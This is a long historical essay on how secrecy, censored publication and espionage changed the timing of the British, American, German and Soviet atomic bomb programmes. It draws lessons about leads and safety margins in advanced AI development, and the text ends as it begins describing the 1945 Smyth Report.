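# How secrecy and leaks changed the pace of strategic technology races, and what this implies for AI

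## Leads, leaks and safety margins: the ideas needed

A strategic technology race is one in which rivals believe that having a technology first, or not being far behind, will decide their relative power. The race for the atomic bomb in the 1940s is the best-known case, and governments and companies now describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms. The leader usually tries to keep its knowledge secret, and its rivals try to obtain it. The question is whether secrecy gains the leader time, and whether the leader then uses that time to make the technology safer.

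Gaining time through secrecy does not mean the leader will use it for safety. A leader could gain three years and spend all of them building a bigger version of the same technology. But secrecy has to gain time before the leader can use any of it for safety.

### Counting the time

The *lead* is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the nearest rival reaching it. The United States exploded its first atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, so the American lead was four years. A lead can be harder to measure when it is unclear what counts as reaching the capability. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) dates the first American fusion bomb (the much more powerful hydrogen bomb) to 1952 and the first Soviet one to 1953, but adds that the 1953 device got most of its power from fission, the process used in earlier atomic bombs, and that a fully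 fledged Soviet fusion bomb came only in 1955. The American lead was therefore one year or three, depending on whether the 1953 device counts as a fusion bomb.

A *leak* is any unintended passage of knowledge to a rival. Spies cause leaks, and so do careless disclosures and departing staff. A rival can also infer things, for instance from the fact that a group of well-known scientists has stopped publishing. Deliberate sharing with an ally is aid and not a leak, though it can move the dates just as far. The *counterfactual date* is an estimate of when the rival would have succeeded without the leak or the aid. Two lines of arithmetic connect these terms:

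lead = rival's date − leader's date

rival's date = counterfactual date − time saved by leaks

In an invented example, the leader succeeds in year 4 and the rival, working alone, would succeed in year 7, so the lead is three years. If a leak saves the rival two years, the rival succeeds in year 5 and the lead shrinks to one year.

The *safety margin* is the part of a lead that the leader can use to reduce danger without a rival overtaking it. If the leader in the invented case wants eighteen months of testing before it puts the technology to use, a lead of three years is long enough but a lead of one year is not. The margin depends on the true lead, but the leader plans around the lead it thinks it has. If it doesn't know about the leak, it will start testing in year 4, believing it has plenty of time, and the rival will catch up in year 5, before the testing is finished.

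### Three things to hide

"The secret" of a technology may mean how to make it work, that it can work at all, or how far a particular project has got. Outsiders can learn these things in different ways, and learning one does not necessarily reveal the others.

The familiar kind of secret is how to build a technology, including its designs, measurements and recipes. The fact that it can be built at all is a much smaller secret. Ord calls it a single bit of information, but an important one, because in the early 1940s governments did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, or how much it would cost. Ord compares their position to an auction in which every bidder pays and a bid that turns out too low buys nothing. *Proof of feasibility*, the knowledge that something can be done without knowledge of how, removes most of the fear of bidding. A leader gives rivals this proof when it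 openly uses or demonstrates its technology. The Soviet government enlarged its programme immediately after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

After the war, some scientists argued that the only real secret had been that an atomic bomb was feasible, and that Hiroshima had revealed it to everyone. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that they were trying to resist calls for more secrecy, and that they assumed its aim was a permanent American monopoly. Better-informed generals such as Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), had the more modest aim of raising a rival's costs and delaying its success. Theirs is the right test for measuring leads, and by that test secrecy that delays a rival by two years has worked, even if the rival eventually succeeds.

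Competitors can also hide how far they have got. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes elaborate Soviet measures to stop the West from learning about the Soviet nuclear programme, at a time when American intelligence badly wanted to know how much uranium the Soviets had. This kind of concealment changes how much time a rival thinks it has, without directly slowing its engineers. A rival that guesses wrong may relax or panic.

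### What an atomic bomb requires

Most of the evidence comes from nuclear history, which takes a little physics to follow. When a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split into two lighter pieces, a process called *fission*. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass turns into energy. The split also releases neutrons, usually two, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history. If those neutrons split further nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a *chain reaction*. It produces heat and power when controlled, but can cause an explosion if it isn't.

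Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. About 0.7 per cent is *uranium-235*, a slightly lighter form that can. A uranium bomb needs concentrated uranium-235, and because the two forms are chemically identical, separating them is slow and extremely expensive. Ord attributes about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget to this separation.

The other route uses *plutonium*, an element heavier than uranium that physicists first isolated in 1941. It is made in a *reactor*, where a controlled chain reaction runs in natural uranium and some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. Slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium-235 than fast ones, so these reactors contain a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons. The two candidates in the 1940s were very pure graphite and heavy water, which is water made with a heavier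 form of hydrogen. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them chemically, which is dangerous but far easier than separating two forms of uranium.

A bomb's chain reaction keeps going only if the lump of material is large enough, and the minimum amount needed is called the critical mass. A *gun-type* bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 down a barrel into another, so that two pieces too small to explode become one that is big enough. This bomb was fairly easy to design, but the method does not work with plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that sets off the reaction too early, and the bomb fizzles unless the material comes together faster than a gun can bring it together. An *implosion* bomb solves this by using carefully shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, but it was exceptionally hard to design.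 The United States dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima and, three days later, a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

The uranium route thus needed a gigantic factory but only a simple idea, while the plutonium route needed a cheaper factory and a very difficult idea. Ord calls the factory work "grind" and the ideas "insight", and estimates that scientific work took only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money. Ord adds that this figure understates the importance of insight, because no country could have hired many more first-rate physicists during the war at any price.

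A programme's *bottleneck* is the input whose scarcity sets its pace. It may be ore, computer chips, skilled people or a design idea, and a leak saves time only if it eases the bottleneck. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018, Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. Soviet scientists had by then found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, reportedly thought this find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. A stolen blueprint could not have saved that year, because it would not have supplied any uranium. Savings on different inputs also do not always add up. If ore supply and design work run in parallel, saving a year on the first and two years on the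 second shortens the programme by less than three years.

Skill can also be a bottleneck. *Tacit knowledge* is skill and judgement that people learn by practice and that documents do not fully convey. In Wellerstein's reconstruction, Groves argued for secrecy partly on the grounds that a rival starting from scratch would have to reinvent many tricks of the trade and much industrial know-how.

Bottlenecks also bear on Ord's argument about AI. Key ideas leaked from the American and British bomb programmes between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. Ord argues that if AI projects leak at that rate, rivals will always be just behind and the leader will have almost no time for safety work at the end, so safety research must proceed alongside other work from the start. That conclusion may well be right, but a leak of ideas does not necessarily mean a short lead. The Soviet Union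 had many of the ideas within those two years and still needed four years after the first American test to explode a bomb. Ord's argument holds where ideas are the bottleneck, but it is weaker where a rival that has the idea must still mine materials, build facilities or train models.

### Dating what did not happen

Records usually show when the leader and the rival each acquired the technology, but not when the rival would have acquired it without the leak. The time saved is the difference between the rival's actual date and that unknown date, so any estimate of it depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the leak.

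One way historians make that judgement is to pick a crucial piece of knowledge and ask when the rival would otherwise have had it. Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, estimates that spying saved the Soviet bomb programme two years, mainly because the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Two assumptions push this figure up. The first is that Soviet physicists would not have thought of the plutonium route themselves in those 29 months, although American, German and British physicists had all worked it out on paper by early 1941. The second is that a programme with about twenty scientists and very little uranium could make full use of the idea in 1943.

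In *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reasoned that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned from spies by the end of 1945, the American programme would have been at least eighteen months further on by 1951. It concluded that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least that much. But this estimate is based on what the information would have been worth to the richest programme in the world. The same information might have been worth more to a poorer country that could not afford to try every method at once, or less to one still looking for uranium ore.

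Estimates of a leak's effect are hard to compare unless they specify which events they remove from history. If the Soviet Union had had no spies but Hiroshima had still happened, it would still have had proof that a bomb was feasible and a strong reason to hurry. Removing Hiroshima as well creates a very different scenario. In May 1945, before Hiroshima, the heads of the Soviet project were asking for about 400 more people for its main laboratory, according to Holloway's interview. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, most of them in mining and construction.

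Nobody can rerun history to check how much a leak helped. In the Soviet case, even what did happen is hard to interpret because, as Wellerstein notes, Soviet scientists redid the work themselves and did not entirely trust what the spies had sent. Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff where his information came from. Many of them believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Decades later, those scientists were the obvious people to ask, but they had never been in a position to know how much the spying had helped.

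Others had reasons to slant the story, because the more spying mattered, the more credit goes to intelligence officers rather than physicists. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project had helped to found, attacked the memoir of the Soviet spymaster Pavel Sudoplatov for offering neither evidence nor a plausible motive when it accused American scientists of helping Moscow. Vladimir Putin, a former intelligence officer, gave the spy George Koval a posthumous honour in 2007 and credited his "recipe" for a mechanism in the first Soviet bomb, as Pazzanese reports in *80th Anniversary of the Trinity Test*. Memoirs and tributes like these are of little use for dating events. Witnesses with less at stake disagree too. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 about a weapon of unusual power, Stalin said he hoped the Americans would use it on Japan,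 according to Truman, but the British foreign secretary recalled that he said thank you, and the Soviet interpreter that he only nodded.

The surviving records also overrepresent failures of secrecy, because leaks lead to arrests, confessions and trial transcripts, while a kept secret may leave no record. A tally of the documented cases will therefore make secrecy look less effective than it was. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, looked for studies of whether American secrecy had worked against Germany, its original target, and found almost nothing in print. Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that it had, since German officials may have heard something and disbelieved it, or failed to pass it on.

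Undiscovered leaks have the opposite effect. Army security caught no spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and for about five years after the war the laboratory seemed to have kept its secrets. The figure of eighteen months rests on the Joint Committee's 1951 list of four betrayers, which was wrong. The list included Bruno Pontecorvo, who had fled east the year before, though the committee admitted it had no proof that he had spied before then. It left out Oscar Seborer and Theodore Hall, a young Los Alamos physicist who had described the implosion bomb to the Soviets. Seborer's role stayed hidden for seventy years, until Klehr and Haynes (2019) pieced it together in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, partly from a few dozen pages among tens of thousands in the FBI's files.

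Ord writes that spying is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years. We can be fairly confident that it saved some time, since Holloway also thinks that Soviet physicists could have continued without the intelligence, only more slowly. We can be much less confident about how much time it saved. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway calls his whole analysis of Stalin's nuclear policy "inevitably incomplete and provisional", a phrase quoted in *The Project*, Conquest's review of the book.

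### Why so much of the evidence is nuclear

Scholars return to the atomic bomb because its importance was plain from the start, because historians have studied it closely, and because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. Ord calls this something of a natural experiment, but the British told the Americans what they had found, and the Soviets took information from both, so the five programmes provide rather fewer than five independent trials. Writers on AI still rely heavily on the case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security.

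The nuclear record probably understates how much time a leak can save for AI. Bombs need ore and enormous plants, so a thief with a stolen document still had years of building to do. A trained AI model is a digital file that a thief with suitable chips can copy and run straight away. The nuclear record may also overstate how easily secrets escape, because the Soviet Union was an ally of the countries it spied on and had sympathisers in their universities and laboratories. Ord grants that this may have been unusual luck, but guesses that spying will continue to work well for those who choose to use it.

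It is harder to tell in which direction other differences push. Private companies do most AI development, as Hatz notes, and they need to win customers as well as keep secrets. AI leads are also harder to measure. The American lead on the bomb can be put at four years because a bomb either explodes or does not. AI is a general-purpose technology whose abilities arrive unevenly across tasks, so two developers can each be ahead on different tasks at the same time.

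## Withholding scientific results: nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, when nobody knew of a nuclear process that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that British physicists responded coolly, because they thought, correctly, that the reactions Szilard had in mind would not work, and because they found secrecy alien to science.

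The discovery of fission in Germany in December 1938 gave Szilard the process he had lacked. Fission could sustain a chain reaction only if each split released enough neutrons, and in January 1939 nobody had measured how many it released.

### The failed agreement of 1939

Szilard wanted to keep any encouraging measurement secret from Germany. He expected one to come from Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York or from Frédéric Joliot-Curie, then usually called Joliot, in Paris. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi first responded "Nuts!" and then explained that he thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

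On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication, and promised to cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot's team in Paris assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. On 18 March the team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

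The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to a delay because most of the others at a meeting wanted one. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban, cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would hold off printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed to go along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

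The Paris team answered that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported on neutrons from uranium in February. Szilard cabled back that those neutrons were a harmless by-product, emitted seconds after fission. Joliot still chose to publish. Later in April, he wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question. Weart adds that the team also published because it believed in open science, expected power stations long before bombs, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the pact. As far as the team knew, only two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group were behind the pact.

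George Pegram, who headed physics at Columbia, then decided to publish too. By Szilard's account, Pegram was misinformed. Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that the news had spread, but Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy. In both Paris and New York, people gave up the secret partly because they wrongly thought it was already out.

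On 22 April the Paris team published its estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote to the war office. A secret meeting on fission followed on 29 April, and the war office started a secret project immediately after, according to Ord. The paper also prompted the physicist G. P. Thomson to warn the British government.

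A successful pact seems more likely to have gained months than years, though the gain is hard to estimate. Weart calls the pact's failure disastrous. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were then counting fission neutrons, so silence from both would have left German physicists to do a difficult experiment themselves. But silence would not have hidden fission itself, a German discovery, or the idea of a chain reaction, which Ord says Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each had within about a week of one another.

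### Censorship by physicists in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the neutral United States and Soviet Union kept publishing. The American government set up a uranium committee that October but left decisions about secrecy to the physicists. In February 1940 Szilard withheld a paper in which he calculated that a reactor would probably work. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He knew this was a lot to ask of young physicists who had not yet made their names, so he suggested a fund to compensate them.

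That spring Anderson and Fermi measured that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as the moderator in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but Pegram, who had changed his mind since the previous year, now sided with Szilard, and Fermi gave way. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard's reply implied that there was an official effort to withhold such papers, although the government had refused to organize one. Turner then asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

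Szilard did not reach everyone. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in California, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not seen that their work was related to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review system. Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee released the harmless ones and showed the others only to a few researchers, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks, it controlled all American publication on fission. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. When Glenn Seaborg's group identified plutonium that winter, it sent two letters to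 the *Physical Review*, and a review in *Inference* notes that the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

### Did the graphite secret hold Germany back?

The largest effect claimed for this censorship concerns the carbon measurement. German physicists rejected graphite in favour of heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart writes that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports the same story by quoting Arvin Quist's history of American classification, which attributes the German choice to an erroneous measurement. On this view, the American paper would have corrected the Germans' mistake.

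The physicist Walther Bothe made the German measurement in January 1941. He and Peter Jensen built a ball 110 centimetres across from the purest graphite that Siemens sold in quantity, put a neutron source in the middle and lowered the ball into water. Their aim was to find the diffusion length, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread through a material before it absorbs them. The shorter the length, the stronger the absorption:

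absorption = 1 ÷ (3 × N² × scattering × L²)

Here L is the diffusion length and N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume. "Absorption" is how likely an atom is to capture a neutron, and "scattering" is how likely it is to deflect one. Physicists express both as target areas, in units called barns. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had guessed that carbon's absorption was 3 millibarns (thousandths of a barn), which implied a diffusion length of 61 centimetres. Bothe measured a diffusion length of 36 centimetres, which implied an absorption of 9.2 millibarns.

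Either carbon absorbed more neutrons than Heisenberg thought or the graphite contained an impurity. To find out which, Bothe burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the few grams of ash, where he expected any impurity to remain. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns of the absorption, so he attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that a reactor of carbon and natural uranium would stop multiplying neutrons if carbon's absorption reached 7.8 millibarns. Bothe concluded that even very pure carbon would hardly be suitable.

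Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked this experiment with modern data and found two sources of error. Bothe used too low a figure for scattering, which made his absorption figure about a fifth too high. They consider this his most important and most avoidable mistake. The graphite also contained boron, much of which escaped as vapour when he burned the graphite. They think it unfair to blame him for missing this, because nobody fully understood the process until the 1950s. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so the Siemens graphite's boron, at about seven atoms per million, captured more neutrons than all the carbon. On the corrected figures, the absorption cross-section was 7.7 millibarns for the Siemens graphite and about 3.2 for pure carbon.

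Fermi burned a graphite sample within two weeks of Bothe and was equally puzzled by how little the ash absorbed. Szilard guessed that boron had escaped, but a physicist at National Carbon, a large graphite maker that had measured the boron in this graphite for him, thought this unlikely. Park and colleagues think the secret American figure of 3.0 millibarns was close to the truth largely by luck, because flaws in the experiment made commercial graphite look as good as pure carbon. Better raw material rescued the American reactor. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited a small Pennsylvania company that made graphite from an exceptionally clean petroleum coke, the solid left over from refining oil. Better coke and hotter furnaces brought absorption down to 4.1 millibarns, and Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942.

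Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers badly needed the remaining coke. German scientists also found the boron. Wilhelm Hanle reported in April 1941 that it might explain Bothe's result, and by February 1942 German Army Ordnance accepted that the true absorption of carbon was "probably smaller". It still rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. The army's stated objection was therefore supply, not cost. Park and colleagues conclude that the decision was rational and did not depend on Bothe's error.

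There is some evidence against Park and colleagues' argument. In 1947 a former Siemens factory director told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, and Heisenberg agreed that it probably could have. Park and colleagues suspect that the director meant a small quantity cleaned by heating, which removes most impurities but not boron. They also admit that few Siemens records on the raw materials survive. National Carbon, too, had told Szilard in 1941 that boron-free graphite would take more research than it cared to do, but the Americans kept looking and so found a source.

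If the American measurement of neutron absorption in carbon had been published in 1940, the Germans might also have kept looking for purer carbon. It would have shown that carbon was good enough and that any bad result came from impurities. But the American figure matched Heisenberg's guess, so it would have confirmed what he already assumed, and German officials had worked out the role of impurities for themselves by early 1942. Secrecy therefore deprived Germany of at most a year or so of searching for cleaner carbon, which the country probably could not have made by the hundred tons. The correct figure even appeared in a German physics journal in 1942, when Kurt Diebner and two colleagues misreported Bothe's result as 3 millibarns. It did not revive the graphite reactor, though the army had already made its decision by then.

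Ord writes that Soviet physicists correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite would be and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940. If so, the fact that Szilard fought to conceal was in print that year, and neither the Germans nor the British, who had also measured graphite wrongly, made use of it. However, Ord gives no reference for the paper, and Weart says that Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon. They may both be right, because Ord explains that the Soviets put graphite aside after planning to mix it evenly with uranium, an inefficient layout that seemed to need enriched uranium. Physicists might have paid more attention to the same result in a paper by Fermi.

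Katja Grace reaches a similar conclusion about the whole campaign in her study of Szilard. *New report* (2015), a summary of the study by its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the campaign probably slowed the German project in expectation. It adds that this may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

### Unread papers and a noticeable silence

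The neptunium letter that caused such alarm in June 1940 seems to have helped nobody at the time. Soviet physicists had access to the journal but used the letter only in 1943, after spies had told them about plutonium. German physicists worked out the plutonium route in July 1940, a month after the letter appeared, but Ord believes that countries which had not yet made neptunium overlooked the letter. A published result helps a rival only if someone there reads it and recognizes its use, and even McMillan and Abelson had not recognized the use of theirs.

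Censorship also alerted the Soviets. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission and inferred that they were working on a bomb. Ord, following Rhodes, dates the Soviet inference to 1940, but Linda Hall Library dates it to 1942, when Flerov searched the journals, found nothing on fission from Britain, America or Germany for two years, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. The Nuclear Museum also dates his letters to Kurchatov and Stalin to 1942. The later date is much more likely for Flerov, since Breit's system began only in the summer of 1940 and nobody could have seen a two-year gap before 1942. The 1940 date may come from a different episode. Flerov and a colleague discovered that year that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and Ptak, a bookseller who blogs about the history of science, repeats a claim that the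 lack of any American response made the Soviets suspicious.

TIME publicly reported the censorship during the war, writing that American scientific journals had adopted it voluntarily and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice because so little new research could be printed. Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb might be possible before Flerov noticed the silence. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had argued for military work on atomic energy, relying mostly on papers published abroad. Flerov's inference added that other governments were taking the possibility seriously. It is hard to tell how much Flerov's letter influenced Stalin, since spies were reporting to Moscow in the same period.

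### Why withholding partly worked

Szilard's scheme failed in 1939, and Breit's similar one succeeded in 1940. Breit needed agreement only from physicists in one country, who sent nearly all their important papers to a single journal. He also had a position at the National Academy of Sciences, whereas Szilard had no job. Personal trust helped both men, because Breit had known Szilard for years and Weisskopf could approach the Paris team through a friend. But friendship did not persuade Joliot that every competitor would stay silent. By June 1940 the German army was overrunning France, and American physicists no longer needed much persuading. The promise to preserve their papers' original dates let them delay publication without losing credit.

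How long a secret lasted depended on how hard it was for others to rediscover. The carbon measurement required four tons of graphite, more than any single American customer had ever ordered, and German physicists got it wrong when they tried. Turner's prediction required only theoretical reasoning, and German physicists reached it about two months after he did. Soviet physicists learned of it only in 1943, from spies. Withholding Turner's paper may therefore have gained almost no time against Germany but nearly three years against the Soviet Union.

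In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein gives the early campaign only modest credit for keeping results out of print. He thinks it mattered more because it got physicists used to having others review their papers for security. Civilian officials took over that review during 1940 and 1941, and the army then absorbed it into the Manhattan Project. The physicists who started the review had expected it to be temporary.

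## What spies and official disclosure gave the Soviet bomb

American censorship kept the idea of a plutonium bomb from Soviet physicists until March 1943, when spies supplied it. By then Soviet agents had been sending home British and American nuclear secrets for about eighteen months. Ord cites a Soviet estimate that the material eventually totaled 10,000 typewritten pages.

### The spies and what they passed on

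The first important document to reach Moscow was a summary of the MAUD report, which arrived in autumn 1941. In the report, completed that July, a committee of British physicists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Ord and Holloway name the source as John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001), a study based on Russian publications, instead names the diplomat Donald Maclean.

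The most valuable spies were two physicists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, joined the British bomb project in 1941 and worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. Theodore Hall was 19 when he offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He said the Soviet Union needed to follow the bomb's progress so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Both men described the implosion bomb and reported on ways of separating uranium-235.

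Other spies supplied specific pieces of information or material. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, described the shaped explosives and handed over a piece of the bomb's trigger. Russell McNutt supplied plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, gave his contacts 162 micrograms of uranium-235. Oscar Seborer's contribution is less clear. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* quotes an associate's boast that Seborer gave the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but the American files that might show what this meant were still secret. Known spies made up fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's workers.

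### Why Moscow distrusted the reports

For about a year, Soviet leaders did nothing with the MAUD summary. Holloway said in an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that this was because the German army was approaching Moscow and because Lavrenti Beria, head of the secret police, thought the material from his British agents was too good to be true. "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar," Beria told an intelligence adviser, according to The Independent. Stalin also suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources it needed for the war.

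Beria could judge whether an agent seemed loyal, but not whether a calculation was right. According to The New York Review of Books, the government did not tell scientists about the intelligence when it asked them in 1942 whether to resume nuclear research. Igor Kurchatov first saw the file that autumn, as he was taking charge of the programme. He reported that the MAUD report was clearly the work of very good physicists, and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

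Kurchatov then had to use the material without revealing it. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, says he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars and left his colleagues to investigate them. This protected the spies and also tested their reports, because physicists who had not seen the American results had to reach them on their own. Kurchatov wrote that espionage let the programme bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

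Kurchatov's own knowledge had gaps. The spymaster Pavel Sudoplatov claimed that Moscow had a full report on Fermi's first working reactor by the end of January 1943. Time's *Did Oppenheimer Really Help Moscow?* points out that a memo in the appendix of Sudoplatov's book contradicts this. In July 1943 Kurchatov was still predicting that the Americans might achieve a chain reaction "in the near future". Either the report never arrived or nobody showed it to Kurchatov, who most needed it.

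Kurchatov knew what the Americans were doing but lacked the means to match it. In a September 1944 letter to Beria, he described an unprecedented concentration of scientific and engineering power abroad and called the state of Soviet work "completely unsatisfactory". His laboratory had employed only 74 people that April, 25 of them scientists.

### Three technical choices

The tip about plutonium changed which material the Soviet programme set out to make. On 22 March 1943 Kurchatov wrote a note about an element he called eka-osmium, now called plutonium. He reasoned that if it behaved like uranium-235, the programme could make it in a "uranium boiler" (a reactor) and use it in a bomb. Making plutonium became his main task that year, and it fuelled the first Soviet bomb.

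Spies also changed how Soviet physicists planned to build the reactor. The physicists had planned an even mixture of uranium and moderator, which seemed to need uranium enriched in uranium-235 because uranium-238 in such a mixture absorbs many neutrons while they are slowing down. If the uranium sits in separate lumps, neutrons can escape into the moderator and slow down there before entering another lump. In 1943 the Soviets learned that the British and Americans were designing reactors for natural uranium. According to Ord, this prompted them to consider uneven layouts, and they found the efficient one, a regular lattice of lumps, almost immediately.

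The valuable information was that natural uranium would work. A spy could report this briefly, and it was easy to check because Soviet physicists could do the rest themselves. It is much harder to say how long they would have taken without it. Fermi and Szilard saw the problem with even mixtures in July 1939, and Szilard thought of the lattice within days. German physicists, who were also very able, did not try a lattice until February 1945.

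The details mattered much more for implosion. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, told Higgins (*Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*) that one of the most helpful items was a cross-section of the American device. But the sketches came without all the calculations. "We had to repeat all the work done by the Americans," he said, to make sure the sketches were not disinformation.

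Having both Fuchs and Hall as sources made such a trick less likely. If the Americans had a one in five chance of controlling any given spy, and caught or missed each one independently, the chance that they controlled both would be one in twenty-five. The real chance was probably higher, because an agency that found one spy might well find the other. Agreement between Fuchs and Hall gave no protection against honest mistakes, because both reported the work of the same laboratory and would have passed on any error in the Los Alamos design.

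The people using the designs had personal reasons to want this reassurance. Khariton and his colleagues thought that the state might be secretly keeping a second team to replace them if their test failed. He implied to Higgins that they would then have been punished.

### Hiroshima as proof

Before July 1945, Fuchs had told Moscow that the United States planned to test a bomb on 10 July and, if it worked, to use it on Japan. Soviet intelligence also reported the test, which took place on 16 July. Neither report led to a crash programme. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that created a Special Committee under Beria with authority to give orders to any ministry. Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like. You won't be refused."

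Spies had already reported that a bomb was feasible, but Soviet leaders could dismiss those reports as planted disinformation until the destruction of Hiroshima proved that a bomb worked. That proof mattered less to Kurchatov, who had believed since 1942 that a bomb could be built, than to the people who controlled labour and money.

Hiroshima proved that a bomb was feasible, but it also showed what the bomb meant for Soviet security, so the effect of the proof alone is hard to isolate. Holloway thinks that Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had not previously understood the part the bomb would play in international relations. Afterwards Stalin expected the United States to use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. He might have acted more slowly if a neutral country had proved the bomb feasible by demonstrating one in a desert.

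The American explosions also settled an argument among Soviet scientists. Khariton's group had its own design and did not want to abandon it for a foreign one. But the plutonium bombs exploded in New Mexico and over Nagasaki used the design that Fuchs and Hall had described, so the Americans had, in effect, tested the Soviet Union's stolen plans. The leadership decided to copy the American bomb first because, as Khariton put it, "here was a plan that had already been tested". The plans showed Soviet scientists what kind of bomb had worked, and the explosions confirmed a design that had come from sources Beria distrusted.

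### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government gave the press an account of how it had made the bomb. Most people call the account, officially titled *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the Smyth Report, after its author, the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the physics, described the reactors that made plutonium, and identified which methods of separating uranium had worked.

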